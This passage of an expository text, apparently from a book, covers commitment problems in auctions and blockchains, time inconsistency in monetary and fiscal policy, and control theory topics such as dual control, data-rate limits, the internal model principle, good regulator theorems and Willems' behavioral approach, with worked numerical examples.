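The seller could also use cryptography to prove that she followed the rules. In a commitment scheme, each bidder first publishes a scrambled version of his bid. This hides the number, and he cannot later unscramble it into a different one. Once all the scrambled bids are public, the seller can no longer invent a bid of $99.

But the seller can publish fake commitments under other names before she knows the real bids. Suppose she commits to bids of $70, $80, $90, $110 and $120, and the real bids turn out to be $100 and $60. She opens the first three and leaves the other two sealed, so the winner pays $90. If each commitment requires a deposit of $20, which she loses by not opening it, the two sealed bids cost her $40, and she ends up $10 worse off than if she had been honest. (A single fake bid that she always opens works like a secret reserve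 price, and gains her nothing on average if her public reserve price was already the best.)

Somebody has to hold the deposits and publish the commitments. Akbarpour and Li list what bidders typically need, including a public bulletin board, a sound way to create and share keys, and a service whose operator promises to release the decryption keys only at a set time. Bidders who no longer have to trust the seller about the bids still have to trust this operator.

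A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, can serve as the bulletin board and hold the deposits. It also has its own auction, in which users bid to have their transactions included in the next block and the block's producer chooses among them. Suppose a block has room for three transactions, everyone in a full block pays the lowest bid in it, and users bid 10, 8 and 3. An honest producer collects 9. If she replaces the lowest bid with a transaction of her own that bids 8, the other two users pay her 16, and she gets her own payment back. Since 2021, Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has destroyed the basic part of each fee, which depends on how full earlier blocks were. A producer who fills space with her own transactions therefore loses that part of the fee on each one.

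Researchers have recently studied such fake bids in single-object auctions. Banchio and colleagues report a 2024 result by Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden that, among optimal auctions, only the Dutch auction is "strongly shill-proof". In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it, so a seller who accepts under a false name just keeps her own object. But Banchio and colleagues find that even the optimal Dutch auction may not be credible when the seller's cost is private. If the earlier bidders have all declined, she can secretly lower the reserve price for the last one, who does not know he is last.

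Ethereum's producers have to destroy the fees because the other computers in the network reject any block that breaks this rule. The operators of those computers run software that does this because they expect the rest to do the same. This is the kind of enforcement Myerson describes, with no court or other enforcer outside the game. It can also support more than one set of rules. In 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, most of the network switched to software that reversed the theft. A minority kept the old rules, and the ledger split in two.

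## The policymaker as a player: time inconsistency and the limits of control

The garage owner lost money because she could not commit to next month's price. Governments have the same problem with inflation, taxes and flood defences. But for about thirty years after the Second World War, many economists who advised governments used models in which this problem could not arise. They treated the economy as a plant and the government as its controller, much as an engineer treats a room and its thermostat.

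### The economy as a plant

Some of these advisers had trained as engineers. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) describes how Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, began in 1946 to apply methods for electrical systems to models of national economies. In 1949, Bill Phillips, another engineer, built a machine in which water flowing through tubes represented national income.

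The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government needs as many instruments as it has targets. Suppose a unit of public spending raises output by 2 and inflation by 1, and a unit of monetary tightening lowers each by 1. To raise output by 3 without raising inflation, the government can use three units of each instrument, but it cannot reach both targets by changing spending alone. Henri Theil studied governments that weigh their targets against each other by minimizing a sum of squared deviations from them. In 1957, he showed that if the model is linear and its random disturbances average zero, such a government can plan as if there were no disturbances.

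Economists then took up optimal control, a set of methods for finding the whole course of action with the lowest total loss. About 40 economists and 20 engineers met at Princeton in 1972 to discuss using it. The staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, simulated a range of policies using a model with hundreds of equations. Some economists wanted to replace that range with a single policy calculated using optimal control.

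These methods assume that the plant's present behaviour does not depend on the controller's future actions. This is true of a heated room, whose temperature tonight does not depend on whether the tenant plans to turn off the heating tomorrow. But a union negotiating wages takes into account what it expects the government to do about inflation.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists began to assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that the probabilities they assign to future events are the actual ones, given what they know. Buiter (1980), in *The Role of Economic Policy After the New Classical Macroeconomics*, calls the name "a minor abuse of language" because a rational person would weigh the cost of gathering information against its benefits, whereas the theory assumes that people have already finished learning.

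A simple model shows why expectations matter. Let π be inflation in per cent, let πᵉ be the inflation that people expect, and let y be the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose

y = π − πᵉ.

One explanation is that workers and firms agree on wages in advance. If prices then rise more than they expected, labour is cheap relative to prices, so firms hire more of it.

Now suppose a government has kept inflation at zero on average, with random ups and downs. People expect zero, so in the records each extra point of inflation comes with an extra point of output. If the government raised inflation to 2 per cent permanently, people would come to expect 2 per cent, and output would return to normal. An adviser who relied on the records might wrongly conclude that output would stay 2 per cent above normal. The relation in the records held only because people expected zero inflation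 under the old policy.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that an equation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change how they behave when the policy changes. This is now called the Lucas critique. Lucas complained that the idea that permanent inflation could produce a permanent boom had gone from "obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy". He wanted economists to describe a policy as a rule and work out how people would behave if they knew the rule.

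Chatelain and Ralf restate the critique in engineering terms. Let next year's inflation be Aπ + Bi, where π is this year's inflation and i is the interest rate, and let the central bank set i = Fπ. Inflation then changes by a factor of A + BF each year, and economists cannot tell from the records how much of this comes from the economy and how much from the bank. Lucas wrote that they could not solve this problem even in principle. Chatelain and Ralf think this is overstated, because economists could work out B from events that affect only the bank's decisions.

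They admit that such events are hard to find. Economists' estimates of B in the 1980s often implied that higher interest rates led to higher inflation, probably because central banks raise rates when they expect inflation. In the same way, someone who knew nothing about radiators might conclude from records of their use that they make the weather cold. But even a correct estimate of B would not fully answer Lucas, because A and B partly describe how households and firms respond to their situation, and these responses can change when the bank changes F.

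### Plans that the planner will abandon

Some economists, such as Milton Friedman, had long wanted governments to follow fixed rules. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, says that until 1977 their case had a logical weakness. A government with discretion (the freedom to decide afresh each time) could always do what a good rule required and could also change course if necessary, so binding it seemed to have no advantage.

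In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that there is one. They had set out to show that optimal control works when people have rational expectations, but changed their minds, partly because of criticism from the economist Christopher Sims. Two periods are enough for their basic argument. The government chooses policies p₁ and p₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on p₂ as well as p₁. Everyone agrees on a measure S of how well society does.

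When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past. The government can no longer affect it, so it chooses p₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself in the first period would also count the effect of p₂ on x₁. This adds another term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The best plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that the government will want to abandon it later, unless the later policy has no effect on people's earlier decision or a change in that decision makes no difference to society's welfare. Kydland and Prescott call the policy that the government follows without commitment "consistent", because at each date it is the best choice from then on.

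One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that living there is worth 20 to a group of families, a flood would cost them 80, and levees would cost the public 50. If the families knew that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But once their houses are there, spending 50 to prevent a loss of 80 is sensible, so the government will do it. The families foresee this and build houses there, and society spends 50 for a benefit of 20. A law against building on the plain would avoid the loss.

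Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, the best policy is to let every firm make it, but inventors who expected this would do less research. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies were holding back investment because they expected price controls. A tax on the profits from existing wells cannot change past drilling, but it can discourage new drilling by companies that fear another such tax.

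In each case, the government knows exactly how its actions work and wants what is best for society. Kydland and Prescott explain the failure by saying that economic planning is "a game against rational economic agents", not a game against nature. They conclude that "there is no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning" if people have rational expectations.

### Inflation that nobody wants

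Their best-known example is inflation, which we can work through with the equation y = π − πᵉ. Suppose society's loss is

π² + (y − 2)²,

so that people dislike inflation and would like output to be 2 per cent above normal. People form their expectations first, and then the government chooses π. The possibilities include these:

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
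| Government is bound to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Government surprises people | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Government has discretion and people foresee its choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Government chooses zero when people expect 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 16 |

For any expectation πᵉ, the loss is lowest when π = (πᵉ + 2)/2. If people expect zero, the government chooses 1. If they expect 1, it chooses 1.5. Its choice matches their expectation only when they expect 2. Inflation is then 2 per cent, output is no higher than it would have been with zero inflation, and the loss is 8 instead of 4.

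People need not start with rational expectations for this to happen. If expected inflation moves only halfway towards actual inflation each year, a government that always makes the best immediate choice has a loss of 2 in the first year, 3.1 in the second and 4.1 in the third. After that, its yearly loss keeps rising towards 8. (In 2025 and 2026, economists were still studying how people learn to forecast.)

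The example depends on the government wanting output above its normal level. Chatelain and Ralf object that this gives policymakers a different goal from the public's. However, Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, describes a model where the government wants what a typical household wants. Each household sells its own product and tries to charge more than the others. This keeps prices too high for everyone, and surprise inflation would reduce the harm. The problem can therefore arise even with an honest government, but only if people's private decisions affect others.

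Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that changes its tax credit for business investment. Economists estimate how firms invest, the government calculates the best policy from the estimate, firms adjust to the new policy, and the economists estimate again. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but the process ended with a policy much worse than leaving the credit alone. In another, each round made the economy less steady. The government fails in these simulations because it repeatedly misjudges how firms will respond, which illustrates the Lucas critique. Chatelain and Ralf point out that this is different from time inconsistency.

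### Reputation and conservative bankers

Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) pointed out that a government chooses inflation many times. Suppose people expect zero inflation as long as the government delivers it, but expect 2 per cent for a year after any surprise. A surprise reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2 and raises next year's from 4 to 8. If next year's losses count at least half as much as this year's, the government gains nothing from the surprise. But the government can also sustain 2 per cent inflation forever if people always expect it. The threat of higher expected inflation fails if everyone knows which year will be the last, as cooperation does between ordinary players in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

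A reputation also depends on what people can observe. Following a 2001 paper by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe, Stokey compares two promises a central bank might make. If it promises slow growth of the money supply, people see only the resulting inflation, which also depends on chance. They must sometimes punish an honest bank, because otherwise a dishonest one could always blame bad luck. If it promises a fixed exchange rate, anyone can check whether it has kept its word. The country then imports foreign inflation, but a bank that cannot commit may prefer this promise even when it makes inflation somewhat less steady.

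In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. To see the advantages and drawbacks, suppose a disturbance s also affects output, so that y = π − πᵉ + s. The disturbance s is equally likely to be 2 or −2, and the government sees it only after people have formed their expectations. Suppose also that the banker gives inflation four times the weight that society does.

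| Policy | Inflation | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 − s/2 | 10 |
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 0 | 8 |
| Conservative banker | 0.5 − s/5 | about 7 |
| Binding rule that responds to s | −s/2 | 6 |

The banker reduces average inflation to 0.5 per cent, but he does less to steady output than society would like. His appointment also needs protection, because when people expect 0.5 per cent and s is zero, the government would prefer 1.25 per cent and so has a reason to overrule him.

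The best policy in the table is a rule that responds to disturbances. Buiter confirmed that discretion leads to poor results when people look ahead. He also proved that, in models with uncertainty, there is always a rule that responds to new disturbances and does better than the best fixed rule. A fixed rule can be worse than discretion. If s were 3 or −3, the average loss would be 13 under zero inflation and 12.5 under discretion.

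### Promises as state variables

Optimal control often uses dynamic programming, a method Richard Bellman developed. It works backwards from the last period to find the best action in every possible state. This requires that the best plan from tomorrow onwards depend only on tomorrow's state, not on how the system reached it. Time inconsistency breaks this requirement, because the best plan made today also depends on what that plan leads people to expect.

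In a simple example, a country has a sudden rise in oil prices. This year's inflation equals the inflation that people expect for next year, plus this year's output, plus 5 for the oil shock. Next year the shock will be over, and inflation will equal that year's output. The government wants inflation and output to be close to zero in both years, so its loss is the sum of the squares of these four numbers.

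Without commitment, the government will choose zero inflation next year. The best it can do this year is inflation of 2.5 and output of −2.5, for a total loss of 12.5. Suppose instead that it can promise inflation of −1 next year. This year's inflation can then be 2 with output of −2, and next year both will be −1. The total loss is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. But next year, with the oil shock over, the government will see no reason to depress output, so it will want to break its promise.

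Economists restored dynamic programming by adding the promise to the state. Call the promised inflation m. Next year the government has to deliver m, which costs 2m². This year it chooses m and y₁ to minimize

π₁² + y₁² + 2m², where π₁ = m + y₁ + 5,

and the answer is m = −1. In a longer problem, each year's government inherits a promise, keeps it and makes a new one. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations and the Feasibility and Desirability of Stabilization*, had already noted that Bellman's principle holds if policy must justify the decisions people made in the past.

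Chatelain and Ralf use this later work to argue that the 1977 conclusion about control theory was overstated, and they add that control engineers had already discovered the problem. In 1973, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz studied games in which a leader announces a strategy and a follower responds. They proved that the leader's best strategy at the start is generally no longer best if he recalculates it later. Kydland cited them in 1975. When he presented his ideas that year, a control engineer in the audience remarked that one just had to treat it as a problem in game theory.

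Chatelain and Ralf are right about the mathematics, since control methods can find the best plan for a government facing people who look ahead. But the equations do not make next year's government follow that plan, so Kydland and Prescott's warning still applies to any government that cannot bind itself.

Chatelain and Ralf also blame the 1977 paper and the Lucas critique for delaying research. Economists took more than fifteen years to adopt methods that engineers developed in the 1980s for controlling systems whose equations are uncertain. In their view, Lucas, Kydland and Prescott chose their tools to support fixed rules, since they applied optimal control to households and firms but not to governments. This seems unfair to Kydland and Prescott. Although they recommended constant tax rates and steady growth of the money supply until economists understood business cycles better, they also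 reported in 1977 that simple rules responding to economic conditions did better than discretion in their simulations.

### Commitment in practice

The gold standard was the closest that governments came to running money by a rule, but Fischer describes it as far from automatic. An 1844 act limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. The Bank exceeded the limit in several crises, and Parliament usually excused it afterwards. Central banks were supposed to tighten credit when gold flowed out and loosen it when gold flowed in, but a study of eleven countries between 1880 and 1914 found that they mostly did not. Some countries left the gold standard and later returned. Fischer still considers it closer to a rule than the system of the 1980s, because central banks had one clear aim, to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price.

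Alan Blinder, whom Chatelain and Ralf quote, thought that the Vietnam War, the end of fixed exchange rates and two rises in oil prices explained the inflation of the 1970s better than the theory did, though that inflation had at first looked like evidence for the theory. He also noted that central banks and governments began painful reductions in inflation soon after 1977, even though the theory suggested that they would give in to the temptation to inflate.

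Reputation could explain why they did not. In the numerical example, a government that faces expectations of 2 per cent and chooses zero has a loss of 16 in the first year instead of 8. If people then expect zero, its loss is 4 lower in every later year. Choosing zero is worthwhile if the government gives each year more than two-thirds of the weight of the year before. A less patient government would keep putting it off.

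Stokey thinks that many of the worst policies come from incompetence or pressure from interest groups, not time inconsistency. She models a country where patient and short-sighted governments alternate at random. The patient governments suffer because of what people expect from the short-sighted ones. A simple rule that is hard to change can help, because it restrains the short-sighted governments a lot and the patient ones only a little.

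But somebody has to enforce the rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass laws on taxes and money that take effect after a two-year delay, though a later Congress could repeal it. Laws that protect central bankers have the same weakness. In August 2025, President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. He cited allegations about her mortgages, which she denied. A court let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal, so in this case the protection depended on judges.

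### What the adviser is for

If the government is a player that does what is best for itself, it is not obvious what an economist's advice can change, a difficulty Sargent (1984) examined in *Autoregressions, expectations, and advice*. Economists typically estimate a model by assuming that households and firms did the best they could while the government followed some arbitrary rule, and then recommend a better rule. But if the government was also doing the best it could with the same knowledge, no better rule exists, and economists can only use the model to explain what the government did. If the government was not doing the best it could, the economist should explain why everyone else was. The households in the model should also have allowed for the chance that the government would take the advice.

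Sims had argued that most policy changes are not the complete breaks that the Lucas critique describes. On his view, a government that asks for a forecast before setting interest rates is doing what it has always done, and people already expect it to respond to forecasts, so such advice is part of the existing rule. After reading Sargent's 1984 paper, Lucas wrote to him, "With friends like you, Chris [Sims] doesn't need enemies," as Sargent recalls in *Evolution and Intelligent Design* (2008).

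Trade economists encountered a similar problem. Bhagwati, Brecher and Srinivasan, in *DUP Activities and Economic Theory* (1984), distinguish two ways of spending resources on politics. In one, people compete for the revenue from an existing tariff, and an economist can still ask what would happen if the tariff were lower. In the other, people lobby for the tariff itself, so the model determines the tariff too.

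Suppose a tariff gives steelmakers 30 and costs steel users 50. The steelmakers are few and well organized, but the users are too numerous to organize, so a minister who depends on campaign money imposes the tariff. An economist can calculate that abolishing it would gain society 20, but the minister already knows this. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997) compare telling such a government to lower tariffs with telling a monopolist to lower its prices, or telling dinosaurs to wear overcoats. The determinacy paradox is that advice seems pointless when the government's incentives already determine its policy. They distinguish it from the Lucas critique, which concerns what would go wrong if a government took certain kinds of advice. The one-sentence abstract of *Will Free Trade With Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?* (1993) claims to resolve the paradox.

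An adviser can make a difference if she knows something the players do not. The minister gains nothing from her calculation, but the steel users may not know what the tariff costs them, and some may vote differently when they find out. Sargent observes that modern theories of optimal policy stress the assumption that everyone shares the same beliefs. Under that assumption, nobody can tell the others anything new, so the paradox is strongest in models with rational expectations and weaker in the real world.

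Advice can also matter when a game has more than one equilibrium. In the repeated inflation game, patient governments can sustain either zero or 2 per cent inflation, and the payoffs do not determine which. If the government publicly adopts an adviser's target of zero, people may expect zero, which gives the government a reason to deliver it. Advice about constitutions does not avoid the paradox so easily, because the people who would have to adopt a new constitution are also players.

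A complete model would include the adviser, her research and its effect on voters, so her advice would be as predictable as the tariff, but it could still be useful. If the model predicts that voters will reject the tariff because she publishes her figures, then without the figures they would not have rejected it. She only loses her position outside the model. Aumann could describe every player's choice from an observer's point of view because his observer had no actions, whereas an adviser wants to change what happens.

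## Controller and plant as separate blocks

An engineer's plant does not form expectations about what its controller will do next, as people in an economy do about policymakers, so one objection to modelling the two separately does not apply. But a controller is also a physical device. Somebody has to set its coefficients, it receives a limited number of measurements, and it may have to work with a plant that nobody fully understands.

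### The standard diagram

Control engineers usually draw the plant as a box with two kinds of input and two kinds of output. The inputs are disturbances and reference signals from outside, and control inputs from the controller. The outputs are measurements, which go to the controller, and controlled outputs, which are the quantities somebody cares about. The control theorist Jan Willems (2006), in *Open Dynamical Systems and Their Origins*, called this picture very effective but thought it too narrow to be a general account of how systems interact.

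For a linear plant, the diagram corresponds to these equations:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u

z = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u

y = C₂x + D₂₁w

Here x is the plant's state now and x⁺ its state one step later, w is the disturbances and references, u the control inputs, z the controlled outputs and y the measurements. The simplest controller multiplies the measurements by a fixed matrix, so u = Ky. Substituting this into the first equation closes the loop:

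x⁺ = (A + B₂KC₂)x + (B₁ + B₂KD₂₁)w.

The tenant's room has one state variable, its temperature T. With W for the temperature outside, the plant's equation is T⁺ = 0.9T + 0.1W + u. Her thermostat sets u = 0.4(20 − T), so the closed loop is

T⁺ = 0.5T + 0.1W + 8.

If a draught cools the room by 1 degree, the room is still 0.5 degrees too cold an hour later, compared with 0.9 degrees if the heating is held constant. The coefficient 0.5 is 0.9 minus the thermostat's 0.4, so it includes the thermostat's response, just as the factor by which inflation changes came to include the central bank's rule.

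This equation includes the controller, so an engineer who analyses it does not rely on Cartesian separation. She can work out, for example, that replacing 0.4 with 2 would make the coefficient −1.1, so each deviation would be 10 per cent larger an hour later, with the opposite sign. But she is still outside the model when she designs the thermostat, and the usual calculation assumes that the controller will apply the factor exactly, costs nothing to run, and can measure and compute without limit.

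### Controlling and learning at once

A controller's inputs can affect both the plant and what the controller learns about it. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied this kind of control in 1960 and called it dual control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains that a controller has to probe an uncertain plant to learn more about it, but also has to be cautious while doing so.

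Suppose the tenant moves to a flat where the radiator valve has no markings. The room is 10 degrees too cold. Turning the valve clockwise by one unit will make it either 1 degree warmer or 1 degree colder, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Nothing else affects the temperature. She wants to minimize the sum of the squared errors over the next two hours.

Her best estimate of the valve's effect is the average, which is zero. If she treated this estimate as the truth, she would leave the valve alone and learn nothing, and her loss would be 100 + 100 = 200. If she turns it by one unit, the room will be 11 or 9 degrees too cold for the first hour, for an expected loss of (121 + 81)/2 = 101. She then knows which way the valve works and can remove the whole error. A smaller turn would be even better here, but if draughts also moved the temperature, she would need a larger one to notice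 its effect.

Engineers often avoid this problem by building an estimator first, and then a control rule that treats the estimates as true. This is optimal if the plant's equations are linear and known, the noise is Gaussian and the loss is quadratic, because the inputs then don't affect the accuracy of the estimates. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that inputs can affect accuracy when the sensor's noise depends on the plant's state, since the controller can steer the plant towards states where the sensor is more accurate. Derpich and Yüksel found systems where inputs do affect accuracy and treating the estimates as true is still optimal.

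Probing is not always worthwhile. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) simulates a controller for an unstable plant whose response to inputs is initially unknown. The plant started close to a path along which it would have settled by itself, so the controller did nothing for three steps. It then randomized its input for one step and quickly learned what it needed about the plant's response.

Finding the best mixture of probing and caution is hard because the controller has to plan for everything it might learn. *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (2023) gives a method for linear systems with constraints, but warns that accurate dual control can require far too much computation for larger systems. An engineer who stops assuming that the controller knows the plant may therefore also have to account for limits on computation.

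### Errors in the controller's own coefficients

Engineers who design robust controllers allow for errors in the plant's equations. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, considered errors in the controller instead. They took published examples of controllers designed with four standard optimization methods and showed that tiny changes to their coefficients could make the loop unstable.

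In one example, the controller had 15 coefficients and was supposed to keep the loop stable even if the plant responded up to 3.5 times as strongly as expected. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, it could tolerate changes of only 0.00002 per cent in its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, calculated that the real limit was 0.0377 per cent, which is about 1,800 times larger but still only one part in 2,700.

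The two measures differ much more for a controller that holds up an object with an electromagnet. Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure gives a tolerance of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ per cent, whereas Moreira and Basilio found that every coefficient could change by up to 6.58 per cent. Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure is the size of the smallest change to the whole list of coefficients that makes the loop unstable, divided by the size of the list itself. Here that change consists almost entirely of lowering one coefficient from 1,468 to about 289, a fall of 80 per cent. The measure is still minute because the largest coefficient in the list is about 8 × 10¹⁷ in size.

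Moreira and Basilio attribute the remaining fragility to badly chosen design criteria, not to the optimization methods. This is plausible for the first controller, whose criterion covered tolerance of a stronger response from the plant but not of a weaker one. Keel and Bhattacharyya reported that fragile loops usually had very little tolerance for changes in the strength or timing of the signals around the loop, so routine checks would reveal many of these designs. But an optimization that assumes the controller's coefficients are exact does not penalize designs that only work if they are.

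### How many bits a controller needs

The thermostat's equation treats T as a real number, with infinitely many digits. A physical controller receives a limited number of bits per step, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum needed to stabilize an unstable plant.

Consider a plant with x⁺ = 4x + u + w, where the disturbance w can be anywhere in an interval of width 1. Suppose the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width L. A message of R bits can distinguish 2ᴿ parts of this interval, so at best it narrows the width to L/2ᴿ. The plant then multiplies the width by 4 and the disturbance adds 1, so the new width is

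4L/2ᴿ + 1.

With 1 bit per step, the width becomes 2L + 1, and with 2 bits it becomes L + 1, so the uncertainty grows without limit in both cases. With 3 bits it becomes L/2 + 1 and approaches 2. The controller's input u can move the interval but cannot narrow it, so a better control rule would not help. Alternating between 2 and 3 bits would also keep the width bounded, because the average only has to be above log₂ 4 = 2.

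In a linear plant with several modes (patterns of motion that each grow or shrink by a fixed factor), the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors, counting only modes that grow. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes how researchers proved versions of this result under different assumptions. A plant with one mode that grows fourfold and another that doubles needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The tenant's room needs no bits to remain stable, because its deviations shrink even without a thermostat. If the link to the controller is noisy, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each growing mode requires its own reliable stream of messages. These theorems give the number of bits needed, but not the energy it takes to obtain and store them.

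### The internal model principle

Some theorists have argued that a good controller must contain a model of the world. The best-supported version of this claim is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s.

The tenant's thermostat asks for 20 degrees, but the room settles at 17 when it is 5 degrees outside. Suppose we add a stored number v to the heating, so that u = 0.4(20 − T) + v, and change v every hour by a tenth of the remaining error:

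v⁺ = v + 0.1(20 − T).

The room can now settle only when v stops changing, which requires T to be exactly 20. v settles at 1.5 when it is 5 degrees outside and at 2.5 when it is −5. The room still settles at 20 if its walls lose heat twice as fast, or if the factor 0.4 is really 0.3.

When the error is zero, v stays constant, as the model assumes the outside temperature does. In this sense, the thermostat contains a model of the weather. If the outside temperature rose by 1 degree every hour, that model would be wrong and the room would settle at 21. To hold the room at 20, the thermostat would also have to store a rate of change.

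In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states the principle in two parts. If a controller uses error feedback and eventually removes the error completely, it contains a copy of the process that generates the signals it has to follow. If it also keeps removing the error when the system's parameters change slightly, it must use both error feedback and such a copy. Wonham proves a general version of the first part using only sets and functions, under further conditions, including that the whole system settles into a pattern set by the outside world.

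Wonham says there is no need to distinguish sharply between controller and plant. The proof does need a boundary between these two and the outside world, which drives them but which they cannot influence. He compares the outside world to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". The comparison fits a heated room, which cannot influence the weather, but not a large company's thermostats, which can influence the gas market.

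Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question two other assumptions in this general version. The first is that the controller stops responding to the plant whenever the error is zero. This fails if the goal is to stay within a range despite noise, because the controller then has to react before the plant leaves the range. The second is that, once the system has settled, each state of the outside world occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. They find this hard to justify, and prove that without it the controller still models the whole system, including itself. But this is a weak sense of "model", since by their definition a clock with no contact with the room is a trivial model of the clock and room together.

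### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a broader claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, and they also applied it to the brain. In their theorem, an event s in the system and the regulator's action r together determine an outcome. The regulator follows a rule that gives the probability of each action for each s, and it is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning that they vary as little as possible.

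The proof first shows that all the actions an optimal regulator uses for a given system event s lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability from one to the other could make the outcome distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy. We can therefore keep one action for each s and discard the rest. This leaves a function from the system's events to the regulator's actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

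Suppose a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees by running on high on cold nights and on low on mild ones. Its setting is a function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. If the heater also chose between gas and electricity by tossing a coin, the room would be just as steady, but the heater's action would no longer be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such regulators and called them "unnecessarily complex". As critics have pointed out, their theorem therefore does not show that *every* good regulator is a model. The theorem also allows the function to be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees with the heater off, a heater that is always off is an optimal regulator and a "model" of the weather. Optimality is judged by entropy, which measures only steadiness, so it makes no difference whether anyone wants the cellar at 12 degrees.

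Conant and Ashby thought that regulating by error could never be perfect, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. They preferred regulation that responds to causes, as when a cow in an icy wind produces more heat before its blood has cooled. Their view is compatible with Wonham's principle, which concerns the error that remains once a system has settled. With the improved thermostat, the room still cools for a while when the weather changes.

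Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, use a different idea of a model to prove a result that covers every regulator. They describe the agent and its environment as one system with no outside inputs. Someone specifies which combined states are good. The agent is a good regulator if the system, once in some set of these good states, never leaves that set.

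For example, suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when its thermostat is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. After each step, a sensor reports whether the temperature is 18 or below, 22 or above, or in between. The thermostat switches on at 18 or below, switches off at 22 or above, and otherwise stays as it is. If the thermostat starts on with the room between 18 and 21 degrees, or off with the room between 19 and 22, the system will always be in one of these two conditions.

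An observer can therefore interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. After one more step of heating, the room must be between 19 and 22, and a report of "in between" rules out 22, which leaves 19 to 21. The thermostat is still on, so the belief attributed to it is still "18 to 21". This is consistent with the evidence but less precise than it allows, which is acceptable because the definition lets an agent forget information. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The result also covers an animal that regulates its own body temperature, and it does not require the agent to observe its whole environment. But it applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

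The attributed model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A regulator with a trivial model may still work well, so Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must build a model of whatever they want to regulate.

In one theory of regulation, the observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and what the agent is trying to do. The theory's definition of regulation treats agent and environment almost identically, so someone observing a thermostat in a room could just as well call the room the agent and say that it regulates the thermostat.

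## Willems' account of control as interconnection

The standard control diagram distinguishes the controller from the plant by assigning inputs and outputs to each. Beginning in the 1980s, Willems developed a theory, now called the behavioral approach, that starts without this assignment. It treats a controller as one physical system connected to another.

### Systems as sets of possible paths

*Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* (Willems, 1998) defines a dynamical system as a time axis 𝕋, a signal space 𝕎 and a behavior 𝔅. The signal space contains the values the system's variables can take, and the behavior is the set of paths through this space that the system's laws allow.

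For the tenant's room, the time axis is a series of hours. A point in the signal space is a combination of room temperature T, outside temperature W and heating u. The behavior contains every sequence of these combinations that satisfies T⁺ = 0.9T + 0.1W + u. It excludes, for example, a path where the room warms from 15 to 20 degrees in an hour while the heating is off and it is 5 degrees outside. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems calls a model an "exclusion law" because it rules out such paths. The equation doesn't specify which variable causes which.

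Interconnecting two systems means keeping only the paths that both allow, so the new behavior is the intersection 𝔅₁ ∩ 𝔅₂. The thermostat's behavior contains every path with u = 0.4(20 − T), whatever the weather. The room's paths that the thermostat also allows satisfy T⁺ = 0.5T + 0.1W + 8, the closed loop that an engineer gets by substitution. Yan, Bao and Huang (2021), in *Behavioural Approach to Distributed Control of Interconnected Systems*, point out that interconnection restricts the choice of paths and creates no new ones.

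Physical connections often do not join an output to an input. Suppose two water tanks each have a pipe. For each tank, the natural input is the pressure at the end of the pipe, and the natural output is the flow. Joining the pipes makes the pressures equal and the flows add up to zero. The connection therefore joins an input to an input and an output to an output, which a signal diagram does not allow.

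### The door closer

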